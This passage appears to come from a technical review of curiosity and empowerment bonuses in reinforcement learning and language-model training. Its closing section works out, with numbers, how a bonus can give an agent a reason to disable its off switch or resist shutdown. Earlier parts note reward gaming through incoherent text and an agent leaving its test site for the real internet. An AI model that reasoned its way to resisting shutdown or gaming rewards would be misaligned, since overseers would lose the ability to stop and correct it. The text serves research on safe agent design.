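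Training also makes the model's answers less varied. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found that as a model concentrated on answers that had worked, it gave fewer different answers to questions it had not yet solved. By the end of training, it had solved fewer of the training questions than the original model did with the same number of attempts.

An earlier use of novelty bonuses was red-teaming, in which one language model learns to write prompts that make another misbehave. An attacker trained only on success tends to repeat a few prompts that work, so a curiosity bonus rewards it for finding new ones. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, from January 2025, added a count-based bonus to training on human preferences. Most later experiments concern reasoning.

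### Scoring the novelty of a text

Long texts almost never repeat exactly, so simple counts don't work. Hashing instead groups too many texts together. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its content, then hashed the lists much as Tang and colleagues hashed images. Most answers landed in the same cell or neighbouring ones, so the counts hardly distinguished them.

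Dai and colleagues instead reward a model for writing text that it finds improbable:

bonus = −average of ln π(token)

Here π(token) is the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. An answer scores 0.11 if each of its tokens had a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if each had a probability of 0.5. Averaged over many answers, the score is roughly the entropy of the model's output per token, so it does not fade with experience as long as the model keeps varying what it writes. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that a model can raise such scores by writing incoherent text. This resembles the noisy-TV problem, except that the model produces the noise itself.

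Gao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Navigate the Unknown*, adapted random network distillation. Their method, first called i-MENTOR and later IMAGINE, gives each whole answer a single score. Scoring the text after every token would train the predictor mostly on the openings of answers, because only long answers have late passages.

Zhang and colleagues estimate visit counts with coin flips, a technique from 2023. Each time the model reaches a state, the program flips 20 coins, records each as +1 or −1, and trains a network to predict the results from the state. The flips are random, so the network's best prediction for each coin is the average of its flips so far in that state. After n visits, the square of that average is typically about 1/n, so it falls from 1 after one visit to about 0.01 after 100. The network also gives similar texts similar predictions, so visiting one raises the estimated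 counts of the others.

Song, Kempe and Munos count only final answers, so they don't need to compare texts. A model gives fewer than 50 different answers to a typical question, even over many attempts, so an ordinary table can hold the counts. Other methods compare a new text with earlier ones. *ExTra* (2026) measures the distance between numerical summaries of the texts, and *Reasoning Under 1 Billion* (2025) rewards answers that differ from a stored set of past failures.

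### Where the bonus enters training

In GRPO, the effect of a bonus depends on whether the program adds it before or after comparing the answers. Suppose a group contains one correct answer with a reward of 1 and one wrong answer with a reward of 0, and the wrong answer earns a novelty bonus of 1.5. If the program adds the bonus first, the totals are 1 and 1.5, the advantages are −1 and +1, and training makes the correct answer less likely. If it adds the bonus afterwards, the correct answer keeps its advantage of 1 and the wrong answer's advantage rises from −1 to 0.5.

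Gao and colleagues add the bonus afterwards, and only to wrong answers, so the model earns it less often as it gets more questions right. Rewarding wrong answers for novelty is risky because a bonus above 2 in the example would favour the wrong answer over the correct one.

Zhang and colleagues limit this risk by letting the bonus change an answer's advantage by at most half. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 can rise only to −0.29. But when every answer in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero, so the bonus adds nothing on questions that the model never answers correctly. Gao and colleagues' bonus is most active on those questions.

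Dai and colleagues limit the bonus to a fraction of the task reward, so it can't turn a penalty into a reward. It still gives more reward to correct answers that are unfamiliar to the model, and it penalizes wrong answers most when the model is confident in them. In ordinary GRPO training, the model was at first more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, but this difference disappeared. With the bonus, the difference lasted throughout training.

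### Gains, filters and schedules

The table shows average accuracy with and without a bonus. The models and tests differ, so the rows can't be compared with each other.

| Method | Test | GRPO alone | GRPO with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Arithmetic puzzles with four numbers | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Dai and colleagues | Four sets of mathematics problems | 48.2% | 50.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Six sets of mathematics problems | 40.5% | 42.2% |

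Gao and colleagues' gain on the puzzles is the largest, although results varied by about 5 points between runs. They also report a 22% improvement on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but this was an increase from nine correct answers to eleven out of 30.

The gains depended on how the bonus weight changed during training. When Dai and colleagues kept the weight constant, average accuracy was 48.2%, the same as without a bonus. It was 48.7% when the weight fell steadily and 50.6% when the weight stayed high early in training and then dropped abruptly.

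Zhang and colleagues count only the most novel 30% of tokens in each answer, and of those only the ones in clusters. They also exclude material irrelevant to solving the problem, such as repeated text, rare characters, and computer code in a task where the model can't run code. Without this last filter, average accuracy fell to 38.9%, lower than with GRPO alone. The filter has to be adjusted for each task, so the bonus needs some of the expert knowledge that a task-independent reward was meant to avoid. Their schedule raises the bonus weight for ten steps and lowers it to a tenth of its peak by step 200, but the GRPO run stopped at step 120, when the weight was still about 44% of its peak.

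Song, Kempe and Munos began with the standard bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of times the model has given that answer to that question. The model solved more training questions but did not reliably do better on new ones. They suspect that repeating wrong answers does harm. If the checker makes no mistakes, one attempt shows whether an answer is correct, yet the bonus is still 0.71 when N is 2.

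Subtracting 0.5 from the bonus consistently improved results on new questions. With this change, an answer earns a bonus until its fourth appearance and a penalty after that. Another version penalizes repeated answers within a group but ignores earlier groups, much as an episodic bonus ignores earlier episodes. With this penalty, the model gave an average of 5.4 different answers in eight attempts at each unsolved question, compared with 4.8 for GRPO alone. The penalty can't ensure exploration throughout training, because a model could avoid it by giving the same eight different answers every time.

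Researchers at Meta, Tencent and the video company Kuaishou took part in these experiments, which used open models with at most 8 billion parameters. The experiments don't show whether any developer uses such bonuses to train the models it releases.

### Assistants that write only the predictable part

Researchers have brought empowerment into language-model training without using a bonus. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) starts from the common complaint that coding assistants write a long block of code and get a decision in the middle wrong. Its method, Empower, teaches an assistant to stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

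The training program takes existing code, cuts it at a random point, and has a language model estimate the probability of each token that follows. The program keeps the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.98 and 0.3, the running products are 0.95, 0.86, 0.84 and 0.25. With a threshold of 0.8, the program keeps the first three tokens. The assistant then learns to write those three and stop.

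Entropy puts an upper limit on empowerment, because a person's next token can't carry more information about the future than the token's own entropy. A predictable token therefore gives the person little control, and the person loses little if the assistant writes it. An unpredictable token may also give little control, since an arbitrary variable name is hard to predict but changes almost nothing. The method also avoids the hovering copilot's problem, because the assistant learns to imitate selected text and receives no reward for keeping the person's options open.

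In tests with a simulated programmer, the trained assistants raised the rate of correct solutions by an average of 192% over assistants trained on ordinary continuations. Ellis and colleagues then had 18 people solve programming problems with Empower and with an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens per suggestion, without telling them which was which.

| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
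| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Of the 18 people, 78% said they would rather use Empower. It made fewer suggestions, so each person accepted about 17, compared with about 21 from the other assistant. The study can't separate the effect of stopping at decisions from the effect of suggesting less. All the tests used competition-style problems, which differ from most everyday programming.

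### Measuring an agent's empowerment

Researchers can also measure empowerment without training an agent to seek it. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimate effective empowerment from transcripts of agents' behavior. Their program, EELMA, learns to identify which later observation followed a given moment, once using only the current observation and once using the agent's action as well. It estimates effective empowerment as the average improvement from knowing the action. In small text games, its estimates ranked states much as exact calculations did, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement.

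Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner then tested four models on copies of real websites. On three of the four kinds of site, agents with higher empowerment did better on their tasks, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. There was no relationship on the shopping site, possibly because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. When all the sites were pooled, the correlation fell to 0.39, compared with at most 0.16 for measures of how varied the agents' behaviour was.

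High empowerment estimates did not always mean useful control. One model left the copy of Reddit for the real internet in 40% of its transcripts, which raised its estimate while it failed its tasks. In a customer-service test for an online shop, where the models completed only 3% to 7% of tasks, the smallest model had the highest estimate because it invented invalid commands and got back a variety of error messages. These would be serious flaws if a developer used the estimate as a reward, because an agent could earn it by leaving the test site or producing errors.

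The measure may be more useful for monitoring. In one test, agents had to find a hidden username and password before they could use a shop's administration pages. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. True mutual information is never negative, so the negative score reflects estimation error. A monitor could flag jumps in the score without a list of forbidden actions.

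### Is varied sampling curiosity?

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, object to calling these methods curious. Schmidhuber is one of the co-authors. They argue that today's language-model agents produce varied outputs from a fixed model, and that a curious agent needs four things:

1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
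3. It chooses actions partly for how much it expects to learn from them.
4. It keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context, the text the model can currently see.

An agent in an open-ended setting must also choose its own questions. For example, an agent studying a new material could generate many hypotheses, test them in any order and add the failures to its context. A curious agent would instead predict the result of each possible experiment under each hypothesis, run the experiment that best distinguishes the hypotheses, and use what it learns in later experiments.

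Amayuelas and colleagues cite Dai and colleagues' method as an example of a bonus that fails the first condition because it scores the model's own output. They grant that a model may meet the first two conditions by reading new observations in its context, but argue that this alone doesn't make it choose informative actions or remember what it learned. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, but usually between tasks, too late to guide the next action.

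The first condition fits mathematics poorly, because the only outside feedback is whether the final answer is correct. A visit count would also fail it, because a count doesn't predict anything about the environment. The dispute is therefore partly about terminology, and it doesn't affect the measured gains in accuracy. It matters more in practice for agents that run experiments or use unfamiliar software, where a varied set of guesses can still miss the most informative test.

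Amayuelas and colleagues think the four conditions are achievable now. They cite WorldLLM, a system that keeps written hypotheses about its environment, revises them as results come in, and chooses actions using only a curiosity bonus. It does this without changing the language model's weights. In WorldLLM, prediction error worked better as a bonus than learning progress, which was harder to estimate.

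## What remains in the agent when the bonus is removed

Designers usually want a bonus only while the agent is learning a task. They can easily remove it afterward, but the agent will already have learned from it.

Suppose an agent can go to a goal or stay beside a lamp that switches on and off at random. The goal gives a task reward of 1 and ends the episode. The lamp gives a prediction-error bonus of 0.25 at every step without end, because no model can predict it. With a bonus weight of β and γ = 0.99, staying at the lamp is worth:

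0.25β / (1 − 0.99) = 25β

The agent therefore prefers the lamp when β is above 0.04. At β = 0.08, staying is worth 2, twice as much as the goal.

Suppose the designer now sets β to zero and the agent continues to learn by Q-learning. This algorithm keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the value of each action in each state, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. After each step, the estimate moves part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

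Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + 0.1 × [r + 0.99 max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Staying at the lamp leads back to the same state, where staying still has the highest estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards 99% of its current value, so it falls by only 0.1%. It takes about 693 updates to halve from 2 to 1, and until then the agent stays at the lamp and earns nothing. If the designer freezes the policy when removing the bonus, the agent never leaves.

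The delay grows with the discount factor and with the size of the old bonus. At γ = 0.999, an estimate of 2 takes about 6,900 updates to halve. At β = 0.8 and γ = 0.99, the estimate starts at 20 and takes about 3,000 updates to fall to 1. Most of the delay occurs because Q-learning's update targets include its own estimates. An algorithm that used the actual return from staying, which is now zero, would halve the estimate in seven updates at the same learning rate.

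These figures assume that the agent already knows what the goal is worth. If the lamp kept it from ever finding the goal, the estimated value of staying decays towards zero, and the agent still has to find the goal by trial and error.

### Old bonuses in estimates and records

*Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (Morere and Ramos, 2020) describes the same problem for bonuses that fade on their own. The bonus for reaching a new area remains in the value estimates after the area has become familiar, so agents explore too much and may go back and forth between neighbouring states. Changing the bonus weight affects only future rewards.

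Their remedy is to learn two values for each action, Q from the task reward and U from the bonus, and to choose the action with the highest Q + κU. The weight κ plays the role of β, but it applies when the agent chooses an action instead of when it receives a reward. In the lamp example, U for staying is 25, so with κ = 0.08 it adds 2. The task value of staying is at most 0.99, which the agent gets by going to the goal one step later. Setting κ to zero therefore sends the agent to the goal at the next step without further learning, and restoring κ turns exploration back on just as quickly.

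A bonus can also remain in the replay buffer, the record of past steps that many agents sample repeatedly as they learn. *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the usual method, which computes the bonus when the agent visits a state, adds it to the task reward and stores the sum. Setting the bonus weight β to zero then changes only new entries, so the old ones still include the bonus.

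Each old entry for staying at the lamp has a reward of 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.02. If a fraction f of the entries are old, staying appears to be worth 2f, so the agent stays until fewer than half of them are old. This takes roughly 50,000 more steps if the buffer holds 100,000 steps, all spent at the lamp. Storing the bonus separately from the task reward avoids this delay.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

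Another approach is to choose a bonus that can never make the lamp more attractive than the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards have this property. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the agent receives this extra reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose potential-based shaping gives the lamp a potential of 2 and every other state a potential of 0, with a discount factor of 0.99. The agent receives a bonus of 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 for arriving at the lamp, −0.02 for each further step there, and −2 for leaving. The discounted total is zero however long the agent stays, even if it never leaves.

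The same cancellation happens on every route. When the rewards are added up with discounting, each potential appears twice with opposite signs, except the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't change. The best achievable value of each action therefore becomes:

Q_shaped(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. An agent that has fully learned the shaped task has an optimal policy for the original one, and the designer can remove the extra reward and freeze the policy.

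Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary, in the sense that any other added reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced several known failures to rewards without this form. In one, a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. In a similar case from 1998, a simulated cyclist rewarded for moving towards a goal learned to ride in small circles. Under potential-based shaping, the penalty for moving away from the goal would have roughly cancelled the reward for moving towards it.

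The theorem needs care when episodes end. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) explain in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that if the final state keeps its potential, the agent can gain by ending the episode in a high-potential state. Setting the final state's potential to zero removes this incentive. They also cite a 2003 result that potential-based shaping is equivalent to giving the agent different starting estimates, so it can speed up learning but does not change the goal.

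Most novelty bonuses are not potential-based. They depend on what the agent has seen before, whereas the original theorem covers only rewards that depend on the current transition. They also usually reward the agent for reaching a new state without penalizing it for leaving. The BeBold bonus is close to potential-based, but it sets negative differences in novelty to zero, so the agent receives no penalty for returning to familiar states. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, note that neither BeBold's successor, NovelD, nor the episodic bonus E3B is potential-based, so either may change the best policy.

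An exact empowerment value is easier to fit in because it is fixed for each state, so a designer could use it as the potential. An agent with a coin worth 3 bits would then lose 0.03β per step by keeping it and 3β by spending it. The total discounted loss is the same either way, so the agent would have no reason to hoard the coin. The next step is to do something similar for bonuses that change with experience.

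### Paying the bonus back

Forbes and colleagues convert a bonus by taking it back before the episode ends. In their simplest method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), the agent receives its bonus as usual until the last step, when the program subtracts all the bonuses collected so far, adjusted for discounting. Suppose the agent earns bonuses of 1 and 0.5 in the first two steps of a three-step episode, with γ = 0.99. At the last step the program subtracts 1/0.99² + 0.5/0.99 ≈ 1.53, which makes the discounted total of the bonuses zero.

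The bonus can still help because value estimates spread backwards slowly. The agent collects the bonus long before it learns about the deduction, and it may find the task reward in the meantime.

A more general version, generalized reward matching (GRM), lets the program deduct each bonus sooner, for example one or ten steps after giving it. Forbes and colleagues tested these methods in a small grid where an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The agent got a task reward of 1 at the goal and a bonus of β/n, where n was the number of times it had visited the same position in that episode. The table shows the average number of steps per episode at the end of training, when the bonus was still in place.

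| Method | β = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | β = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | β = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 35.9 | never learned | never learned |
| Ordinary bonus | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| Deducted at the end of the episode | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| Deducted after 10 steps | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Deducted after 1 step | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 |

With the two larger weights, the ordinary bonus helped the agent find the goal but left it with a slow route, because the bonus for waiting exceeded the loss from reaching the goal later. At β = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, a second step on the same square adds 0.0125, while reaching the goal one step later lowers the discounted goal reward by at most 0.005. At β = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the extra step adds 0.0025 but lowers the goal reward by about 0.007 or more, so waiting lowers the total return.

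Deducting the whole bonus at the end of the episode helped less than the theorem might suggest. The best policy was still the shortest route, but the agents had not learned it after 10 million steps. Forbes and colleagues think that a deduction long after the bonus can mislead the agent for too long, while an early one may teach it to ignore the bonus before it has solved the task.

The three converted methods in the table also subtract the average bonus from each bonus the agent receives. Without this adjustment, the agent assigns a low value to the last steps of an episode, because the deduction falls there. The end-of-episode method then failed to learn the task at both larger weights, and the one-step method failed at one of them.

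The guarantee of PBIM and GRM requires a bonus that depends only on what the agent has already done, which excludes most estimates of empowerment. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GRM also applies only to episodic tasks. An agent that could stay at the lamp forever would never reach the step where PBIM makes its deduction.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) loosens another restriction of the earlier methods, which require the expected total of future bonuses to be the same whichever action the agent takes. Its method lets that total depend on the action and corrects the bonus only as much as needed to keep the best policy unchanged. It improved on an ordinary bonus in complex environments with extremely sparse rewards, where the earlier methods failed.

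### Rewarding what the agent has learned so far

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) argue in *BAMDP Shaping* against taking back a bonus for information at the end of each episode, because what an agent learns in one episode is still useful in the next. They let the potential depend on everything the agent has experienced during training. Their theorem requires a potential that never falls and has an upper limit, so its rises must eventually become tiny. After that, the bonus can't make a noticeably worse policy look best.

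In one example, an agent chooses among 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10 at every pull. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried. With γ = 0.9, if the agent has tried k levers, pulling a new one earns a bonus of 0.9(k + 1) − k and pulling an old one earns 0.9k − k, so the bonus for a new lever is always 0.9 higher. Once the agent has tried all 100, every pull earns a bonus of −10, so the bonus no longer favours any lever and the designer can delete it without changing the best choice.

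In their experiment, an agent with this bonus tried more levers than one without it and still settled on the right lever. A second agent received a bonus for varying its last ten pulls. It kept switching between the right lever and others, because variety still earned a bonus after the agent had nothing left to discover.

The choice of potential also affects learning. In *Mountain Car*, a standard test, a car in a valley has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to reach a flag at the top of the other. The agent receives a reward of −1 per step until the car reaches the flag or 200 steps have passed. Lidayan and colleagues first added a bonus for the car's distance from the bottom of the valley. The agent climbed higher early in training, but eventually learned to avoid the flag to keep collecting the bonus.

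Using the same distance as an ordinary potential removed this incentive but did not help the agent learn, possibly because the car lost reward each time it rolled back. When the potential was instead the greatest distance the car had reached so far in training, which can only rise, the agent learned to reach the flag sooner and did not avoid it later.

Lidayan and colleagues also sketch a version of curiosity that would resist noise. One part gives each state a potential equal to a fixed model's prediction error there. The other rewards the agent when its own model reaches a new best accuracy on a fixed set of examples. Staying at the lamp would earn no lasting gain from the first part, and watching it would soon stop raising the accuracy that the second part rewards. A designer has to make each conversion by hand, and this version also needs a suitable set of examples.

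### Lowering the weight during training

A simpler method is annealing, in which the designer gradually lowers β to zero during training. Forbes and colleagues describe a 2022 method that anneals any shaping reward. Once β reaches zero, the task reward alone determines which behavior is best, but the designer has to keep the bonus long enough to help while leaving the agent enough time to train without it.

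The lamp example shows why that time matters. Suppose β falls steadily from 0.08 to zero over 10,000 updates. It passes the critical value of 0.04 at update 5,000, but the agent's estimate lags about 1,000 updates behind, so the agent leaves at about update 6,000. If β instead falls to zero over 500 updates and the designer then freezes the policy, the estimate for staying is still about 1.57, so the agent never leaves even though the bonus is zero.

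A bonus that shrinks as the agent gains experience doesn't need a separate schedule to phase it out. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that some information-gain bonuses fall to zero once the agent is certain enough about how its environment works. The combined reward then returns to the task reward, provided that the agent keeps learning for long enough afterwards.

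Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, observed this process in a grid of four rooms. A goal ten steps from the start gave a reward of 5, and one 17 steps away gave 10. The agent also received a bonus of β/√n for each action, where n counts the attempts at that action. At β = 5, the bonus for a first attempt equalled the reward at the nearer goal, and for the hundredth it was still 0.5. The agent almost ignored the task reward until the bonus had shrunk enough. When β was too small, it tended to settle for the nearer goal. Over 100 runs at each setting, a larger β led to more varied behaviour, but this effect weakened as the bonus decayed.

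An agent can also turn away from a bonus that is still available. When Henaff and colleagues trained agents on a product of lifetime and episodic bonuses, the episodic bonus rose as the agents learned to collect it, then fell when the task reward began to rise. An available bonus does no harm as long as the agent gets more reward from the task.

Choosing a schedule is difficult because tasks differ in how much exploration they need, and when. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, let the program adjust the balance. They train one policy on the task reward alone and another on:

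reward = (1 + α) r_ext + r_int

The policy trained with the bonus should earn at least as much task reward as the policy trained on task reward alone. When it earns less, the program raises α, which weakens the bonus relative to the task reward. When it earns more, the program lowers α. At α = 0 the two rewards count equally, and at α = 3 the bonus counts a quarter as much as the task reward. The best possible task reward is unknown, so the program uses the task-only policy's current reward as the target.

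In a small maze, an agent earned a reward for every step it spent at a goal at the top. Dots appeared in new places in the bottom corridor each episode. An agent with an RND bonus was drawn to the dots and did worse than an agent with no bonus, but with the constraint it did slightly better. The program first lowered α, held it steady when the agent found the goal, and then raised it.

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on 61 Atari games and calculated the chance that a run of one method would beat a run of another, averaged over the games. An RND agent had a 49% chance of beating an agent with no bonus, so on average the bonus gave no advantage. The constrained agent had a 65% chance of beating the agent with no bonus, and a 59% chance of beating an RND agent whose bonus weight decreased on a fixed schedule.

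In most games, the program weakened the bonus as training went on. In *Carnival*, it strengthened the bonus near the end, and the score jumped at about the same time. A schedule that only lowers the bonus could not have made this change. Results were less consistent when Chen and colleagues replaced RND with the curiosity module's bonus without retuning, so the constraint does not fully remove the need to adjust settings.

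Malegaonkar and colleagues found that a bonus can help under one task reward and hurt under another. Their agents had to find an invisible path by trial and error, and each wrong step sent them back to the start. When the only reward came at the end of the path, the E3B bonus raised the success rate of one kind of memory network from 16% to 56%. When the agents were also rewarded for each step forward, the same network reached 75% without a bonus and 61% with E3B. With these added rewards, E3B lowered success for four of the five memory networks.

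Adding a tiny penalty for each wrong step did not change the best policy. With this penalty and no bonus, every network failed completely, while the same network with E3B succeeded 55% of the time. Removing a bonus too early could therefore leave an agent stuck in a policy that avoids exploring.

### Training before the task exists

Some designers train an agent on a bonus alone, then remove the bonus and give the agent a task. The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB), from 2021, uses this procedure for simulated robots. Each agent trains for up to 2 million steps without a task reward and then has 100,000 steps to learn a task such as walking or reaching for an object. URLB tested eight methods. None solved the whole benchmark, and longer pretraining did not reliably give better results.

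The benchmark measures how useful the earlier training is, so it favours agents whose learned behaviour can change quickly. An agent loses time in the second phase if it keeps seeking novelty or if it has learned movements of no use for the task, and the final score doesn't show which of these caused the delay.

An agent can also keep its knowledge in a model of the environment. In *PC-MLP* (Song and Sun, 2021), the agent learns such a model and plans inside it. After each round, the program gives a bonus to actions that differ from those taken by all the earlier policies, and a planner finds a new policy that maximises the task reward plus the bonus. The program stores every policy so that the model retains what the early ones discovered. In one test, the agent controlled a four-legged robot and explored a maze with no task reward.

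With this design, a designer can remove the bonus and have the planner compute a new policy from the task reward alone. The old bonus does not remain in any value estimate, because the planner starts from the model. The agent's remaining errors would come from places it never explored.

### Keeping the explorer apart from the agent in use

Designers can avoid the problem of removal by deploying a policy that was never trained on the bonus. *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021) trains two policies at the same time. The exploration policy acts in the environment and learns from the task reward plus the bonus. The exploitation policy learns from the same experience, but only from the task reward. In the lamp example, the first policy might stay at the lamp while the second learns that the goal is worth 1. The designer then deploys the second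 policy and discards the first.

The second policy has to learn from actions it did not choose. This is called off-policy learning, and not all algorithms can do it. The second policy also depends on the explorer for its experience, so it learns nothing about the goal if the explorer never leaves the lamp.

DEEP, the 2021 method that replaces stored bonuses, chooses actions by multiplying the probabilities that its task policy and exploration policy give to each action, then rescaling the results. If the task policy gives left 0.7 and right 0.3, and the exploration policy gives left 0.2 and right 0.8, the products are 0.14 and 0.24, so the agent goes left 37% of the time. Only the exploration policy learns from the bonus, and always from its current value, so using the task policy alone removes the exploration at once.

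Never Give Up, an Atari agent that DeepMind published in 2020, trains one network to play with a range of bonus weights, one of which is zero. The network receives the weight as an input and learns from experience gathered at every weight. Its zero-weight policy can therefore learn from rewards that the more exploratory policies found, and the designers can turn off bonus-driven exploration by running that policy.

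Agent57, its successor from the same year, was the first agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a widely used set. It estimates the values of the task reward and the bonus separately, and a selection program chooses among its versions according to the game points each one earns. The program can pick a version with β above zero, so not every evaluation of Agent57 tests its behaviour without the bonus.

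Chen and colleagues train separate policies that share part of a network, and they warn that training one can damage the other. They added a further training goal to prevent this. They also tested a simpler method that keeps the explorer close to the task-only policy. On the games where RND usually helps, this method averaged only 1.5 times the score of an agent with no bonus, while their constrained method averaged more than 400 times that agent's score. A few games with very low baseline scores probably account for much of the difference, but the result fits the explanation that staying close to a task-only policy holds the explorer back when that policy has never found a reward and so has learned nothing useful.

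### The missing test of withdrawal

A direct test would be to set β to zero after training and count how often the agent returns to whatever used to earn the bonus, once with the policy frozen and once with learning still on. A second agent, trained without the bonus, would show how often an agent goes there anyway. A brief search found no such test, although one may exist.

The closest experiments did not measure how long an agent continues to seek surprise after its bonus is removed. Pathak and colleagues moved their curious *Super Mario Bros.* agent to another level without further training and measured how far it got. It still made progress, which suggests that behaviour learned from a bonus can work without one. Mantiuk and colleagues also withdrew their bonuses, but to see how much the earlier training helped. In Jordan and colleagues' four-room environment, the bonus faded gradually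 while the agent was still learning, instead of being withdrawn.

The lamp example gives a prediction that such a test could check. If staying has an estimated value of V and the goal is worth G, an agent that uses Q-learning should stay for about this many updates after the bonus ends:

ln(V/G) / [learning rate × (1 − γ)]

With V = 2, G = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this again gives about 693. Doubling V to 4 would double the delay. The formula assumes a table with a separate estimate for each action. In a neural network, an update for one state also changes the estimates for similar states, so seeking could end much sooner or resume after seeming to stop.

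## Whether these drives make an agent resist being stopped

Setting the bonus weight to zero changes the rewards an agent receives, while stopping the agent ends all of them, so an agent that can influence whether it is stopped may have a reason to prevent it.

### What a stop costs the agent

Suppose an agent receives a weighted bonus of 0.01 at every step, with γ = 0.99. If it keeps running, its future bonus is worth:

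0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1

The agent receives no reward after it is stopped, so stopping has a value of 0. When stopped, the agent loses as much as it would gain by finishing a task with a reward of 1.

Even a small risk of being stopped can give an agent a reason to disable its off switch. Suppose the agent earns a bonus of 0.01 per step and has a discount factor of 0.99, so that running without interruption is worth 0.01 / (1 − 0.99), or 1. If a supervisor stops the agent with a probability of 1% after each step, running is worth only 0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 0.50. Now suppose the agent can disable the switch by spending one step without a bonus. The supervisor might still stop it during that step, so disabling the switch is worth 0.99 × 0.99 × 1, or about 0.98, a gain of 0.48. Lowering the bonus weight shrinks this gain but does not remove it, so a small weight helps only if disabling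 the switch has another drawback for the agent, such as delaying the task reward.

The same reasoning applies to any bonus that is never negative and that the agent still expects to earn. If the bonus fades, as a lifetime count-based bonus does, the incentive to resist being stopped fades too.

### Changing what a stop is worth

Subtracting the same constant from every reward doesn't change an agent's preferences in an environment that never ends, because every policy loses the same total. But when the agent can be stopped, the subtraction can reverse its preference. If the designer subtracts 0.02 from each step's reward in the example, running is worth −1 and the agent does better by getting itself stopped. Subtracting 0.01 makes it indifferent between running and being stopped.

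*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves that an ideal agent that knows exactly how its environment works behaves as if the end of its experience were a state with a reward of 0 forever. The agent therefore avoids actions that lead to certain death if rewards are never negative, and takes such an action whenever one is available if rewards are always negative.

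Bonuses vary over time, so it is hard to choose a constant to subtract that leaves the agent indifferent to being stopped. Suppose an agent earns 0.03 per step while it has new rooms to explore and 0.01 afterwards, and the designer subtracts 0.02 per step. The agent has a reason to avoid being stopped while its net reward is positive, and a reason to cause a stop once the net reward turns negative.

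Some imitation-learning algorithms create these incentives by accident. They infer a reward from demonstrations, and many of them wrongly give a value of zero to the end of an episode. *DERAIL* (2020) describes two tests for this mistake. In both, the agent can move between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one test and −1 in the other. An algorithm that learns negative rewards everywhere will end the episode early, so it does well when the true rewards are −1 and badly when they are +1. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the tendency to prolong episodes survival bias and the tendency to end them early termination bias.

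*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) corrects the mistake by learning a reward for the state after the end. A designer could do the same with a bonus by crediting the agent with 0.01 for every step after a stop, for a total of 1. The agent would then lose nothing by stopping, provided the designer had estimated the future bonus correctly. If the credit totaled 1.2 instead, the agent would gain by getting itself stopped.

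Potential-based shaping gives an agent no reason to prefer stopping or continuing if the stopped state has a potential of 0, because the added reward then has the same discounted total whether the agent stops or runs forever. This holds as long as the program also subtracts the potential of the state the agent was in when a stop comes unexpectedly.

Burda and colleagues let the bonus continue after a game over, which also removes the automatic loss of future bonuses when a game ends. Without a task reward, their agents explored more rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* this way than when the bonus ended with the game. This method suits a game that restarts, but after a permanent shutdown there is no next game in which to earn a bonus.

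### Why empowerment goes further

A novelty bonus gives an agent a reason to avoid a stop only because the stop ends its future bonuses. Empowerment also falls when a stop merely becomes possible. Suppose an agent can reliably bring about any of eight outcomes, which gives it 3 bits. If a supervisor switches it off 10% of the time before the outcome appears, whatever the agent does, its empowerment is:

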